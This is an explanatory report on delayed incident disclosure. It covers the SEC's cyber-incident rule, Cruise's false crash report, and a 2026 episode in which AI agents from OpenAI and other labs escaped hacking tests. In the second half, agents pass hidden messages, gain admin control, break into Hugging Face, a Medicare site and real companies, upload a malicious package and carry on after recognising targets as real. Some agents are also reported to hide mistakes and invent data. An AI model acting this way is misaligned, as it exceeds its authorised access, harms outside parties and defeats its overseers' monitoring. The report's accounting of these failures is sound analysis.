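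If the SEC repealed Item 1.05, companies would go back to the general duties that existed before 2023. The associations say these are enough, because companies would still have to correct misleading statements and could announce an incident under Item 8.01 once they knew more. But Yahoo was already subject to most of these duties when it kept silent, and the SEC's penalty came too late to help investors who had bought its shares in the meantime.

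The committee's suggestion would also partly address the complaint about useless filings. If each company had to state when and why it decided an incident was material, investors could tell a precautionary filing from a serious one, and anyone could check whether the company had met the deadline.

### Where the SEC's review stands

In January 2026 the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, opened a review of Regulation S-K, the commission's main set of disclosure requirements, complaining that it had grown from the size of a gym locker to that of an AI data centre. The SEC asked for comments by 13 April, according to DLA Piper's *SEC proposes comprehensive reform of Regulation S-K* (2026). The banking associations sent their letter on 10 April.

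The review does not automatically cover the four-business-day deadline, because Item 1.05 is part of Form 8-K, not Regulation S-K. Regulation S-K contains Item 106, which defines a cybersecurity incident and requires companies to describe each year how they manage cyber risk. The associations want the SEC to rescind both Item 1.05 and Item 106. As a fallback, they propose a narrower definition, borrowed from bank regulators, that would require actual harm to a system or its data and a material disruption to the business. Under that definition, a company might not have to report that a thief had copied its customer records if its systems kept running.

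Item 106 was still in force in mid-June 2026, and companies have continued to disclose incidents. On 7 August, the clothing company Levi Strauss reported under Item 8.01 that an intruder had used social engineering to access three employees' computers, according to the data vendor's list *List all cybersecurity incidents in a date range*.

The SEC has moved faster on other subjects. In June it proposed to withdraw its climate-disclosure rule, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *SEC’s Recission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules*. In November it proposed to simplify what companies disclose about executive pay, the first subject in its review of Regulation S-K. The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) would amend six items of the regulation, but not Item 106.

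To repeal Item 1.05, the commission would have to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons that address its own 2023 findings. DLA Piper notes that a change of policy can be a valid reason, but the process usually takes months. Until it ends, a company still has four business days to tell investors about an incident after judging it material.

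## Cruise's false report on a robotaxi crash

Companies have less discretion over when the reporting deadline starts for driverless-car crashes than for cyber incidents under the SEC's rule. A 2021 order requires operators to report certain crashes within one calendar day of receiving notice of them. Cruise, a robotaxi company about 79% owned by General Motors, met that deadline after a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, but its report left out that the car had dragged a woman about 20 feet.

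The fullest account is the law firm Quinn Emanuel's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the state. The firm interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and reviewed more than 205,000 documents. Its clients were Cruise and GM, and it interviewed no regulators, so its account of disputed meetings relies heavily on Cruise's side.

### The crash

At about 9:29 p.m. a woman was crossing a street against the signal when a Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, concluded that a human driver would probably not have avoided the second collision.

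The stop lasted less than a tenth of a second. Just before the impact, the car's laser sensors detected only the woman's raised leg, and the software misclassified the frontal collision as a side collision. The car was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision but to pull over after a side collision, so it drove forward at up to 7.7 mph with the woman underneath. It stopped again only because one wheel was turning out of step with the others, which the software treated as a fault.

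Cruise was eager to explain that the Nissan's driver caused the first collision, but it said little about the dragging, which its own software caused.

### What Cruise knew by morning

A contractor at the scene that night photographed a trail of blood showing how far the car had moved. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer worked out from the car's data that it had travelled one to two car lengths with the woman trapped, and posted this in a chat channel with 77 employees. Staff discussed this finding at a 6 a.m. crisis meeting attended by more than 100 people. At 6:28 staff received a 45-second video from nine cameras, one of which showed the dragging, and senior leaders discussed it at 6:45.

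Cruise therefore took a little over nine hours to detect the dragging and recognise its importance. It could have done so sooner. The video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but the system did not alert anyone until it had processed the rest of the car's data.

Cruise's communications staff had drafted a statement for reporters just after midnight, before they knew about the dragging. It said the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". They kept giving it to reporters into the afternoon, although senior members of the team knew by then that it was wrong. They also showed reporters a 21-second video that ended at the impact.

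Senior leaders considered correcting Cruise's public statement but decided that doing so would damage the company's credibility. One employee wrote that they were leaning towards not sharing more "unless we're backed into a corner". On 5 October a Forbes reporter asked whether the car had dragged the woman, and Cruise chose not to answer. Forbes published the allegation the next day.

The head of communications argued that Cruise had no obligation to share anything with the press. A company can usually decline to answer reporters, but Cruise was repeating a statement it knew to be false.

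### Why the video did not "speak for itself"

Cruise gave different audiences different amounts of information on 3 October.

| Audience | What Cruise told them on 3 October | When they got or saw the full video |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco's transport, police and fire agencies | Confirmed the dragging when officials asked | 3 October |
| NHTSA | Left the dragging out of a meeting and a written report | 3 October |
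| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Did not mention the dragging | 13 October at the latest |
| California Public Utilities Commission | Did not mention the dragging in a phone call | 19 October |
| Press | Said the car stopped immediately after the impact | Cruise did not show it to them |

Staff told Quinn Emanuel that they had meant to disclose everything by playing the full video and answering questions. They said the video would "speak for itself".

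Before the NHTSA meeting, a company lawyer called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly", and the team prepared an answer about it. But the video kept freezing because of the presenting engineer's home internet connection. Some attendees also recalled that he paused it after the impact to take questions and never restarted it. Nobody mentioned the dragging. Another company lawyer told a colleague afterwards that the video had cut out before the car moved again, so at least one person at Cruise knew that NHTSA had not seen it. Cruise sent the agency the full video at 1:40 p.m.

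Before the meeting, NHTSA had asked Cruise by email how the car behaved "following impact" and whether Cruise's systems or remote staff could tell that someone was trapped underneath. A complete answer would have included the dragging, though one Cruise official later argued that NHTSA could have asked more questions.

The DMV said that the video it saw on 3 October ended when the car first stopped. Most Cruise attendees who remembered the video thought they had played the full version, but one agreed with the DMV. A check of the engineer's computer was inconclusive. According to second-hand accounts, one attendee was relieved that the DMV had missed the dragging and said something like "we dodged a bullet".

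The approach worked once, that afternoon, when the video played smoothly for San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials. They watched it several times and asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath, and Cruise said yes. But viewers had to notice the dragging in one of nine camera views, seconds after watching a car hit someone. A Cruise vice president who watched the video with the mayor's office that morning said she noticed the car move again but not that it was dragging the woman.

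Because Cruise relied on the video, regulators had to discover the worst fact for themselves. If they missed it, Cruise avoided a difficult conversation, so its staff had little incentive to check what the regulators had understood, and no one corrected the record after the failed showings.

### The false report and the question of intent

NHTSA's form required a written description of "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Cruise had a paralegal write the draft, and he said he did not know about the dragging. He sent it to two company lawyers and the communications director. One of the lawyers had called the car's second movement the biggest issue, and the other had noticed that the video cut out. The edits changed "launching the pedestrian" to "deflecting the pedestrian", but nobody discussed adding the dragging. Cruise filed the report at 2:37 p.m., about an hour after sending the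 video.

In its ten-day report, Cruise repeated the omission and said there were no updates. The paralegal had asked colleagues whether anything had changed and misread a reply about the woman's medical condition as covering the whole incident. Cruise corrected the record on 3 November, after GM urged it to.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and bad judgment, and found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. It thought it unlikely that Cruise would try to hide from the DMV what it had shown NHTSA and city officials the same day. The DMV did learn of the dragging from another agency.

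Ten months later, Cruise admitted to the crime of giving NHTSA a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

Quinn Emanuel's finding can be reconciled with Cruise's admission, because the law firm's argument rests mainly on the video, while the charge concerned the written report. Cruise's staff could have tried to show the video in good faith and still chosen to leave the dragging out of the report. Both accounts also have weaknesses, since Cruise was paying Quinn Emanuel and made its admission as part of a deal to avoid prosecution. The evidence best fits the view that Cruise did not want to draw attention to the dragging but had no settled plan to keep it secret. The clearest case of deliberate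 withholding involved the press, because senior leaders discussed a correction and rejected it.

The California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) states that a company can break the commission's honesty rule by omitting essential facts, so state regulators did not need to prove intent. The ruling also objects to a Cruise blog post of 24 October, which claimed that the company had "proactively shared information" with the commission. According to the ruling, Cruise had withheld the full account for 15 days.

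The programmer Dan Luu argued that Cruise's behaviour was normal for the technology industry, and probably more open than that of most large companies in it. If he is right, part of Cruise's mistake was bringing ordinary software-industry habits into a business where a regulator expects a full account of every injury.

### The penalties

| Date | Consequence | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | The DMV suspends Cruise's driverless permits | No fine |
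| June 2024 | Cruise settles with the California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 |
| September 2024 | Cruise signs a consent order with NHTSA | $1.5 million |
| November 2024 | Cruise enters a deferred prosecution agreement | $500,000 |

Cruise lost much of its leadership long before it paid any of these fines. Fortune (2023) reported that its chief executive and co-founder, Kyle Vogt, had resigned by early December 2023. On 14 December Cruise announced it was cutting 24% of its staff. By late January 2024, 11 employees with some involvement in the briefings to regulators had left.

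Cruise first offered the California Public Utilities Commission $75,000. A judge at the commission asked why Cruise should not pay $7,500 for each of the 15 days, or $112,500. Cruise raised its offer to that amount, the maximum the commission could impose, according to Claims Journal (2024). Fortune (2024) had earlier reported a possible fine of $1.5 million. SFist (2024) reported that the commission rejected calls for an independent investigation and that Cruise separately paid the injured woman $8 million.

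NHTSA's order runs for two years and requires Cruise to report every 90 days on its operations, software updates and traffic violations. Cruise also reviewed its past crash reports and added missing details to four of them. Those crashes were minor, but the corrections suggest that Cruise's incomplete reporting was not limited to a single crash.

The criminal agreement runs for three years and requires a safety compliance programme and annual reports. Prosecutors gave Cruise credit for investigating itself, publishing the findings and removing the employees it held responsible. Publishing them was not entirely voluntary, because the judge had already ordered Cruise to file Quinn Emanuel's report with its settlement proposal.

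The three fines total about $2.1 million, roughly what Cruise was losing every half day. Fortune put the company's losses since the end of 2019 at nearly $6 billion, or more than $4 million a day.

### How much the concealment cost

The permit suspensions hurt Cruise far more than the fines did. Under California's rules, the DMV can suspend a permit immediately and keep it suspended until the company satisfies the DMV. Cruise also automatically lost its authority from the utilities commission to carry passengers in driverless cars. By 27 October it had paused driverless operations in all its markets, including those outside California. By contrast, NHTSA's $35 million fine over GM's ignition switch did not stop GM from selling cars.

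Cruise had a lot to lose by being open about the crash. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) had approved an expansion of Cruise's driverless service that August. Cruise was also due to meet the DMV's director on 3 October, the day after the crash, to discuss expanding its San Francisco fleet. But because Cruise depended on permits, losing the regulators' trust was also dangerous.

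The crash might have led to a suspension even if Cruise had been open about it. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives four legal grounds. One is that the cars were unsafe, and another is that Cruise misrepresented safety information. The other two applied to Cruise's testing permit and concern the car's behaviour after the collision and the company's failure to disclose that behaviour.

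The timing suggests that the concealment influenced the DMV's decision to suspend Cruise's permits. The DMV had the full video by 13 October but did not suspend the permits until 11 days later. In between, officials told Cruise at a tense meeting that it had misled them. A political consultant for Cruise then heard from the governor's office that the DMV was angry because it believed Cruise had not shown it the full video. This evidence is second-hand, but it fits what happened at the meeting.

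Other consequences probably came from the crash itself. NHTSA had the full video on the first day and still opened a defect investigation on 16 October, covering four incidents involving pedestrians. In early November Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to fix the software that had caused the dragging, a defect that would have existed even if the company had been candid on 3 October.

Disclosing the dragging at once could have shortened the suspension, though, because Cruise could then have relied mainly on a technical fix when asking for its permits back. It developed an update that would have kept the car still after the collision, but the DMV also wanted it to explain why it had not initially shared complete information.

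The omission also left the public exposed to the defect. On the afternoon of 3 October, Cruise's engineers and safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided against it, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". The DMV could have overruled them, but Cruise had not told it about the dragging.

When NHTSA later closed its investigation, it noted that Cruise had ceased business operations. Cruise's losses had made it unlikely to survive a long shutdown, and it might have failed even without the crash. The concealment most clearly explains the criminal charge and the departures of those who had briefed regulators. It probably also helped turn a fixable software fault into an open-ended suspension, while Cruise needed to expand to reach its target of $1 billion in revenue by 2025.

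## OpenAI's agents, Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal

Cruise's leaders saw a video of the worst part of the company's crash the next morning. A team at OpenAI noticed in late May 2026 that agents were accessing the internet when they were not supposed to, but the company took about eight weeks to grasp how serious this was. By then, its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Another agent had entered a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

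Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to do either. In July the company was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards turned off to measure their full ability. Agents that got stuck went looking for the answers and guessed that Hugging Face might have them. OpenAI said in a technical report on 26 August that the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private collections of code. The agent that entered the Medicare site was researching medical spending for a different task.

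OpenAI told Hugging Face on the same day that it worked out what had happened, and told the public a day later. It took at least 29 days to tell the Australian government.

### What OpenAI's staff saw before the break-in

OpenAI's staff had at least three chances to realise that the agents were out of control before any agent entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. The dates come from the technical report.

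| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the messages |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to agents that were passing messages and moving around an internal network | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
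| 5 July | A second alert showed that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal system | Staff took the system offline, fixed the weaknesses they had found and restarted the tests on 7 July |

On 8 July, the day after the tests restarted, agents were back on the internet.

On 13 and 26 May, agents in training also used other people's Hugging Face accounts. OpenAI found no evidence that this was connected to the July break-in. But anyone who had examined those training runs in May would have learned that agents sometimes used strangers' accounts on the platform they later attacked.

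In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post published with the report, OpenAI said that in early July it did not yet understand the wider implications of the messages and the internet access. It said the existence of the messages was "not apparent to the leaders" responsible for the response on 5 July. That may well be true, but the security staff who responded to the 27 June alert had found the messages eight days earlier. Either they did not pass this on, or the people they told did not see why it mattered. OpenAI said it was still reviewing how its staff had handled these signs.

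The response on 5 July was fast. Within a day, staff had shut down the affected system, cancelled the agents' access and warned the software's supplier about a flaw. But OpenAI treated the incident as a weakness in one piece of software, which it repaired, rather than as evidence that the agents would look for another way out. The agents then found one. GM's engineers made a similar mistake when they classed a stalling engine as an inconvenience.

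OpenAI conceded that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signs could have led it to respond sooner. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, called this verdict careful. The verdict is fair, up to a point, to the staff on call on 27 June. They were watching a test in which agents were supposed to hack, so some alarming activity probably looked like part of the test, and no AI developer had yet reported a break-in on this scale. Hindsight is a much weaker excuse for 5 July, because by then staff knew that agents had taken control of a system outside their assigned tasks. Even without hindsight, that was a reason to keep the tests switched off for longer than two days.

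Most of what is known about May and June comes from OpenAI. The company asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident, and they published 91 pages on the same day as OpenAI's report. But OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period covers the agents' behaviour during the attack but none of the three occasions on which OpenAI's staff might have prevented it.

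### The employees' warnings

On 29 September the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had warned top executives months before the attack. In emails the newspaper had seen, they worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, either to gauge how advanced the models were or to keep them secure. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures, according to Business Standard's reprint of the article, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

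OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company was committed to safety, took every report seriously and had internal channels for raising concerns. He also said that OpenAI knew it had to improve its safety work faster, and that it had slowed some of its research. His reply appears in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the newspaper's article. In it, he defended the company in general terms and did not deny that the emails exist or that the executives gave the answer the newspaper described.

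The warnings show that executives knew, before any break-in had happened, that OpenAI might fail to notice one. The late detection is harder to excuse because executives had heard about the gap from their own staff and put the release schedule first.

OpenAI's technical report supports the employees on the main point. It concludes that the safeguards on OpenAI's released products would have identified the agents' behaviour at Hugging Face as unsafe. OpenAI had left those safeguards off in the tests. Measuring a model's full ability is a good reason to turn off a safeguard that makes it refuse a task, but not one that only watches and raises an alarm, since an alarm would not have changed the test results until somebody acted on it. After the incident, OpenAI said it would use much more computing power to monitor the models' written reasoning.

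In the same article, independent security researchers said they had found flaws that let them read OpenAI employees' internal messages, and others that would have exposed its code and users' chats. They said OpenAI at first disregarded them. Pusateri contradicted this, saying the company acts on such reports at once. The researchers' account is weaker evidence than the employees' emails.

Employees also said that the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily security decisions, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not deeply involved.

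### How OpenAI found out that it was the attacker

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The company said it had contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement, but it did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attacker had reached any of OpenAI's data. Twelve days earlier, OpenAI's responders had caught agents taking over an internal system, and another team had known since May that agents could reach the internet. Anyone at OpenAI who knew both facts and read Hugging Face's announcement had good reason to wonder whether the attacker was one of OpenAI's agents, but it seems nobody who knew both made the connection.

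An alert on 19 July flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI. Agents had begun attacking the company's own systems again, in activity unrelated to the earlier break-in at Hugging Face. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files the agents had stored elsewhere. On 20 July they contacted Hugging Face, which had already cancelled two of the same keys after its breach and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence. OpenAI learned of its role partly by luck. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems again after 13 July, the company might have heard of its involvement from Hugging Face or the police instead.

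OpenAI looks fast or slow depending on which event starts the count.

| Interval | From the break-in at Hugging Face | From the agents' unauthorised internet access |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | 8 days (11 to 19 July) | Almost none (about 26 May) |
| Time to recognise | 1 day (to 20 July) | About 55 days (to 20 July) |
| Time to tell Hugging Face | Same day | Same day |
| Time to tell the public | 1 day (21 July) | 1 day (21 July) |

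Counting from the break-in is the right way to judge OpenAI's candour, because the company could not disclose an attack it did not know about. By that measure, it did far better than Uber or Equifax. Late May is a better starting point for judging whether OpenAI could have prevented the attack, and the company spent most of those 55 days failing to understand something its staff had already seen.

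OpenAI's quick disclosure after 20 July is weaker evidence of openness than it looks. Hugging Face had already announced the attack, the police had a report, and the evidence included the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI probably couldn't have kept its role secret for more than a few weeks, and trying to would have looked far worse than disclosing it. It might have disclosed the incident without this pressure, but we can't tell from this case.

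### What OpenAI told the public, and in what order

In the first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) openly acknowledged that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test. It called the incident unprecedented and its findings preliminary. It also named one of the models, GPT‑5.6 Sol, which customers were already using with more safeguards.

The statement described the test environment as "highly isolated". It did not mention that 16 days earlier, staff had found agents with administrator-level control of a system in that environment, and had restarted the tests two days later. It said that OpenAI's security team had discovered the activity "internally", which was true of the alert of 19 July, but did not say that OpenAI had missed earlier signs.

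These facts came out in stages. On 28 July OpenAI added that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the attack, and a few more accounts in other tests. On 5 August, at a security conference, it described the agents' message board. On 26 August, 36 days after the first statement, the public learned about the late-May observation and the 27 June alert.

Some of that delay was reasonable. OpenAI was reconstructing the actions of many agents, and the people writing on 21 July may not have known what another team had seen in May. But the security staff knew what had happened on 5 July, and disclosing it would have taken one sentence. The omission made the attack look like a sudden failure of a sound system, whereas OpenAI's later report described a failure that had built up over two months.

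The August report gave the authorities more to ask about. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI that week. Attorneys general in other states had asked the company to preserve its internal documents. OpenAI now faced official questions about the incident, so withholding an important fact would carry a risk that it had not carried in July.

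### The Medicare portal

The Medicare case had no public victim to force disclosure. The best record is almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, released to parliament on 23 November after a senator asked for them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranged them into a timeline in Australian time.

Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried to get unpublished data from one government health agency and failed. It then broke into a statistics site run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and took both public and non-public data. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, gave the date as 18 June, probably because it was still 18 June in the United States. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records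 or other personal information.

| Interval | Dates in 2026 | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI detects and documents the intrusion | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI tells Services Australia | 12 August at the latest to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| The government tells the public | 10 to 24 September | 14 days |

OpenAI failed to detect the intrusion for the first 54 days. It discovered the intrusion only because the Hugging Face attack led it to search old records of "billions" of training and test runs. Nobody was looking for such intrusions before 20 July, a month after the agent had left, and finding one short episode in that many records within about three weeks was reasonably quick. The records don't show when a reviewer first noticed the episode or how long the security team needed to take it seriously, so the time to detect it cannot be separated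 from the time to recognise its seriousness.

The detection failure has the same cause as the one before Hugging Face. OpenAI was not watching its agents closely enough to notice when one of them attacked an outside system. If it had responded to the May observation by checking what other agents were doing online, it might have caught the Medicare agent at the time. But cutting off unauthorised internet access might not have helped, because OpenAI allowed limited internet access in some tasks.

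OpenAI's delay over the next 29 days was a choice, because by 12 August its security team had written up the incident and knew whose website it was. OpenAI says it wanted to give the Australian agencies a detailed account once it had finished investigating. It has since accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on press reports and OpenAI's statement.

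GM and Equifax also gave wanting a complete account as their reason, and it has some merit. A vague warning can send an agency's staff searching in the wrong place. OpenAI was also reviewing other incidents at the time, and it may not have known at first how many Australian systems were involved. Bot Mutiny put the number at four.

But OpenAI's conduct that summer counts against the explanation. In July it had published preliminary findings about Hugging Face a day after making the connection. Within a day of the alert on 5 July, it had warned the supplier of its internal software about a flaw. On 28 July it had promised to keep notifying the owners of affected services directly. The promise had no deadline and mainly concerned accounts on commercial services, but it shows that the company understood what an affected owner would expect.

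OpenAI sent the message at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September to an inbox where members of the public can report security problems. It was five paragraphs long and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. It doesn't look like it took a month to prepare. If OpenAI was willing to send a short note and provide the details later, it could have done so on 12 August.

The delay also left the Services Australia website exposed. The agency confirmed the weakness on 15 September. It had evidently been open since June, and OpenAI knew about it for at least 29 days while the agency did not. Another attacker could have used it in that time, though there is no sign that anyone did.

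OpenAI called the incident a "security vulnerability", the term an outside researcher would use for a flaw found in someone else's website. This only partly resembles Uber's false agreement with its hackers, because OpenAI's email stated that its model had read internal files. An attentive reader would have understood that an OpenAI agent had broken in. But the wording and the choice of inbox made the email easy to mistake for a routine tip, which is roughly how the agency first handled it.

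Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met Altman earlier in September and said that Altman did not mention the breach. If Altman knew about it, he passed up an easy chance to tell the government. He may not have known, which would fit what employees said about his distance from security matters. In that case, the people who knew had failed to tell the chief executive before he met Australia's acting leader.

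On the evidence so far, OpenAI delayed disclosing the intrusion but did not conceal it. No Australian official had asked the company about intrusions, its July promise was too vague to commit it to a date, and it reported the incident although no one outside the company had found it. It deserves some credit for reporting, because nobody in Australia appears to have noticed the agent and the intrusion might well have stayed secret had OpenAI said nothing.

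### The government's own delay

Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). The documents show that his own government then took two weeks to tell the public, and spent much of that time passing the news upward.

Services Australia checked the inbox once a day. Its staff opened the email at 2.12 p.m. on Friday 11 September, almost 36 hours after it arrived, and began testing the claim on Monday. On Tuesday 15 September they confirmed the weakness and told the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles the government's cyber defence. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of it on about 19 September, nine days after the email. Services Australia did not ask OpenAI for further details until 22 September, although OpenAI had offered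 a briefing in its first message.

The four days the agency took to confirm the weakness are easy to defend, because a public inbox attracts mistaken and fraudulent reports, and technical staff were already strengthening the site's security while they checked. The next four days are harder to excuse, because by then the agency knew that the weakness was real and that a foreign company's agent had used it. The agency's failure to call OpenAI for 12 days is hardest to explain, since a short conversation would have answered many of the questions its analysts worked on overnight.

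Some caution about going public made sense, because an early announcement could have drawn other attackers to the website. But Information Age reports that government staff also worried in their messages that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready. A government that wants companies to report quickly faces the same temptation they do to control the timing of bad news.

OpenAI accounted for 83 of the 97 days between the intrusion and the announcement, so the slow handling does not excuse it. The slow handling also shows that a company can send a notice without informing the people who need to know. OpenAI could have reduced that risk by phoning the agency or writing to the government's cyber security office. A reporting duty that specifies who must receive the report, like the one for US carmakers, removes much of the problem.

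OpenAI apologised on 29 September and agreed to send its chief strategy officer to face a parliamentary committee in Sydney the following month, according to SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026). The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review. The incident also strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

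### More incidents and a pause in training

The Hugging Face and Medicare incidents were among more than ten known by the end of September. Others included attempts by OpenAI's systems to break into US government agencies' websites without instructions from anyone. In other cases the systems hid their mistakes, invented data or put files on the public internet without permission. 杨, summarising the New York Times, wrote that OpenAI had more such incidents than other developers, though Google, Meta and Anthropic had also reported break-ins by their models. The higher count could mean that OpenAI's agents behaved worse, or that OpenAI searched its records more thoroughly.

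The incidents also disrupted OpenAI's work. By 23 July it had shut down nearly everything that used the family of research models behind the Hugging Face attack, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model. It then delayed training runs for its most advanced models. In late August, Sabin reported that OpenAI was still pausing some work and had put off the release of its next major model, Astra. A month later, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), OpenAI had paused training its most advanced models and said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra.

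OpenAI linked its new safeguards to the attack and, separately, to Astra's abilities, so the attack may not account for the whole delay. Even so, the attack set OpenAI back far more than stopping one test on 27 June would have. Executives had told their staff that testing must continue so that models could come out on time, but the releases were delayed anyway.

This gives future staff conflicting incentives. An engineer who remembers the summer of 2026 may stop a suspicious test early, because letting one run did the company serious harm. But calling an incident serious can halt work across the company, so the engineer also has a reason to hope that it is nothing. How quickly staff recognise an incident depends a good deal on which incentive is stronger, and that depends on how managers treat people who raise an alarm.

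### The dismissals

About two months after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, the Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation into the attack, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact at OpenAI. The third, Jasmine Wang, managed safety programmes. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information and broken its trust. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) sets out the competing accounts.

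Korbak said OpenAI told him orally that it had dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She replied that the company had given her access for recruiting, and that its IT staff had not removed it when she asked. In a joint letter of 8 October, the three denied leaking concerns to the press about the monitoring of Astra. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors less access.

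OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct and clear violations of its information policies, but it did not disclose the details or connect the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute on this evidence. The three have their reputations to protect, and OpenAI has reasons to punish real leaks and to discourage embarrassing ones.

The letter also said that current employees were "afraid to speak". That could be true even if OpenAI had good cause for each dismissal. While the company keeps its reasons private, colleagues have to guess what conduct led to the dismissals, and cautious ones might tell outside reviewers less.

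## How Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed break-ins by their models

After OpenAI announced on 21 July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, three other developers learned that their own models had broken into real companies. Anthropic told the public on 30 July, Meta on 5 August and Google on 18 September. All three had used the same outside firm, Irregular, to test how well their models could hack.

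### The open connection

Irregular's tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into another machine in a fictional scenario and find hidden information, the "flag". Anthropic's prompts told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open, and some models that could not reach their fictional target attacked a real company instead. In one exercise at Anthropic and one at Google, the fictional company had the same name as a real one.

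According to CTech, Irregular said this happened in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Irregular said it was hard to spot because hacking tests are full of suspicious activity. A person familiar with the matter told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards (*Google's AI hacked three companies in testing*, 2026).

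Irregular later confirmed that the break-ins by all three developers' models, and others by OpenAI's models separate from the Hugging Face attack, came from the same issue. Constantin (2026) concluded in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the episode was mostly a supplier-management problem rather than a case of four companies losing control of their models. That explains how the models got online, but not why some kept attacking despite signs that their targets were real.

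| | Anthropic | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ins | One in January 2026, three from April | Date unclear | Three in May |
| How the developer learned | Its own review, 23–24 July; the January case later | Irregular says it told developers in late July | From Irregular, late July |
| Affected companies told | 27 July; the January case later | Date unknown | Date unknown |
| Public told | 30 July; the January case after 31 August | 5 August | 18 September |
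| What prompted disclosure | OpenAI's announcement | A leak to The Information | Questions from The Wall Street Journal |

### Anthropic's quick and incomplete account

Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's announcement. It stopped all its hacking tests the same day, and by the next day had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. It notified Irregular and the three affected organisations on Monday 27 July and published its findings that Thursday, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It reached two of the organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

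Anthropic therefore took about three months to detect the earliest of these incidents and a day to recognise it. It then took three days to contact the affected organisations and six to tell the public. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that for most tests it had only run automated checks on a sample of the records afterwards. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security, told Fortune she was "taken aback" by how long the developers had taken to notice.

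Anthropic also says Irregular did not know about the open connection until Anthropic found it. If so, Irregular probably notified Meta and Google in the last five days of July.

One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public registry for Python code. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's stolen credentials to get further into its systems. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, stole credentials from a company and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, but it carried on. A third, unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

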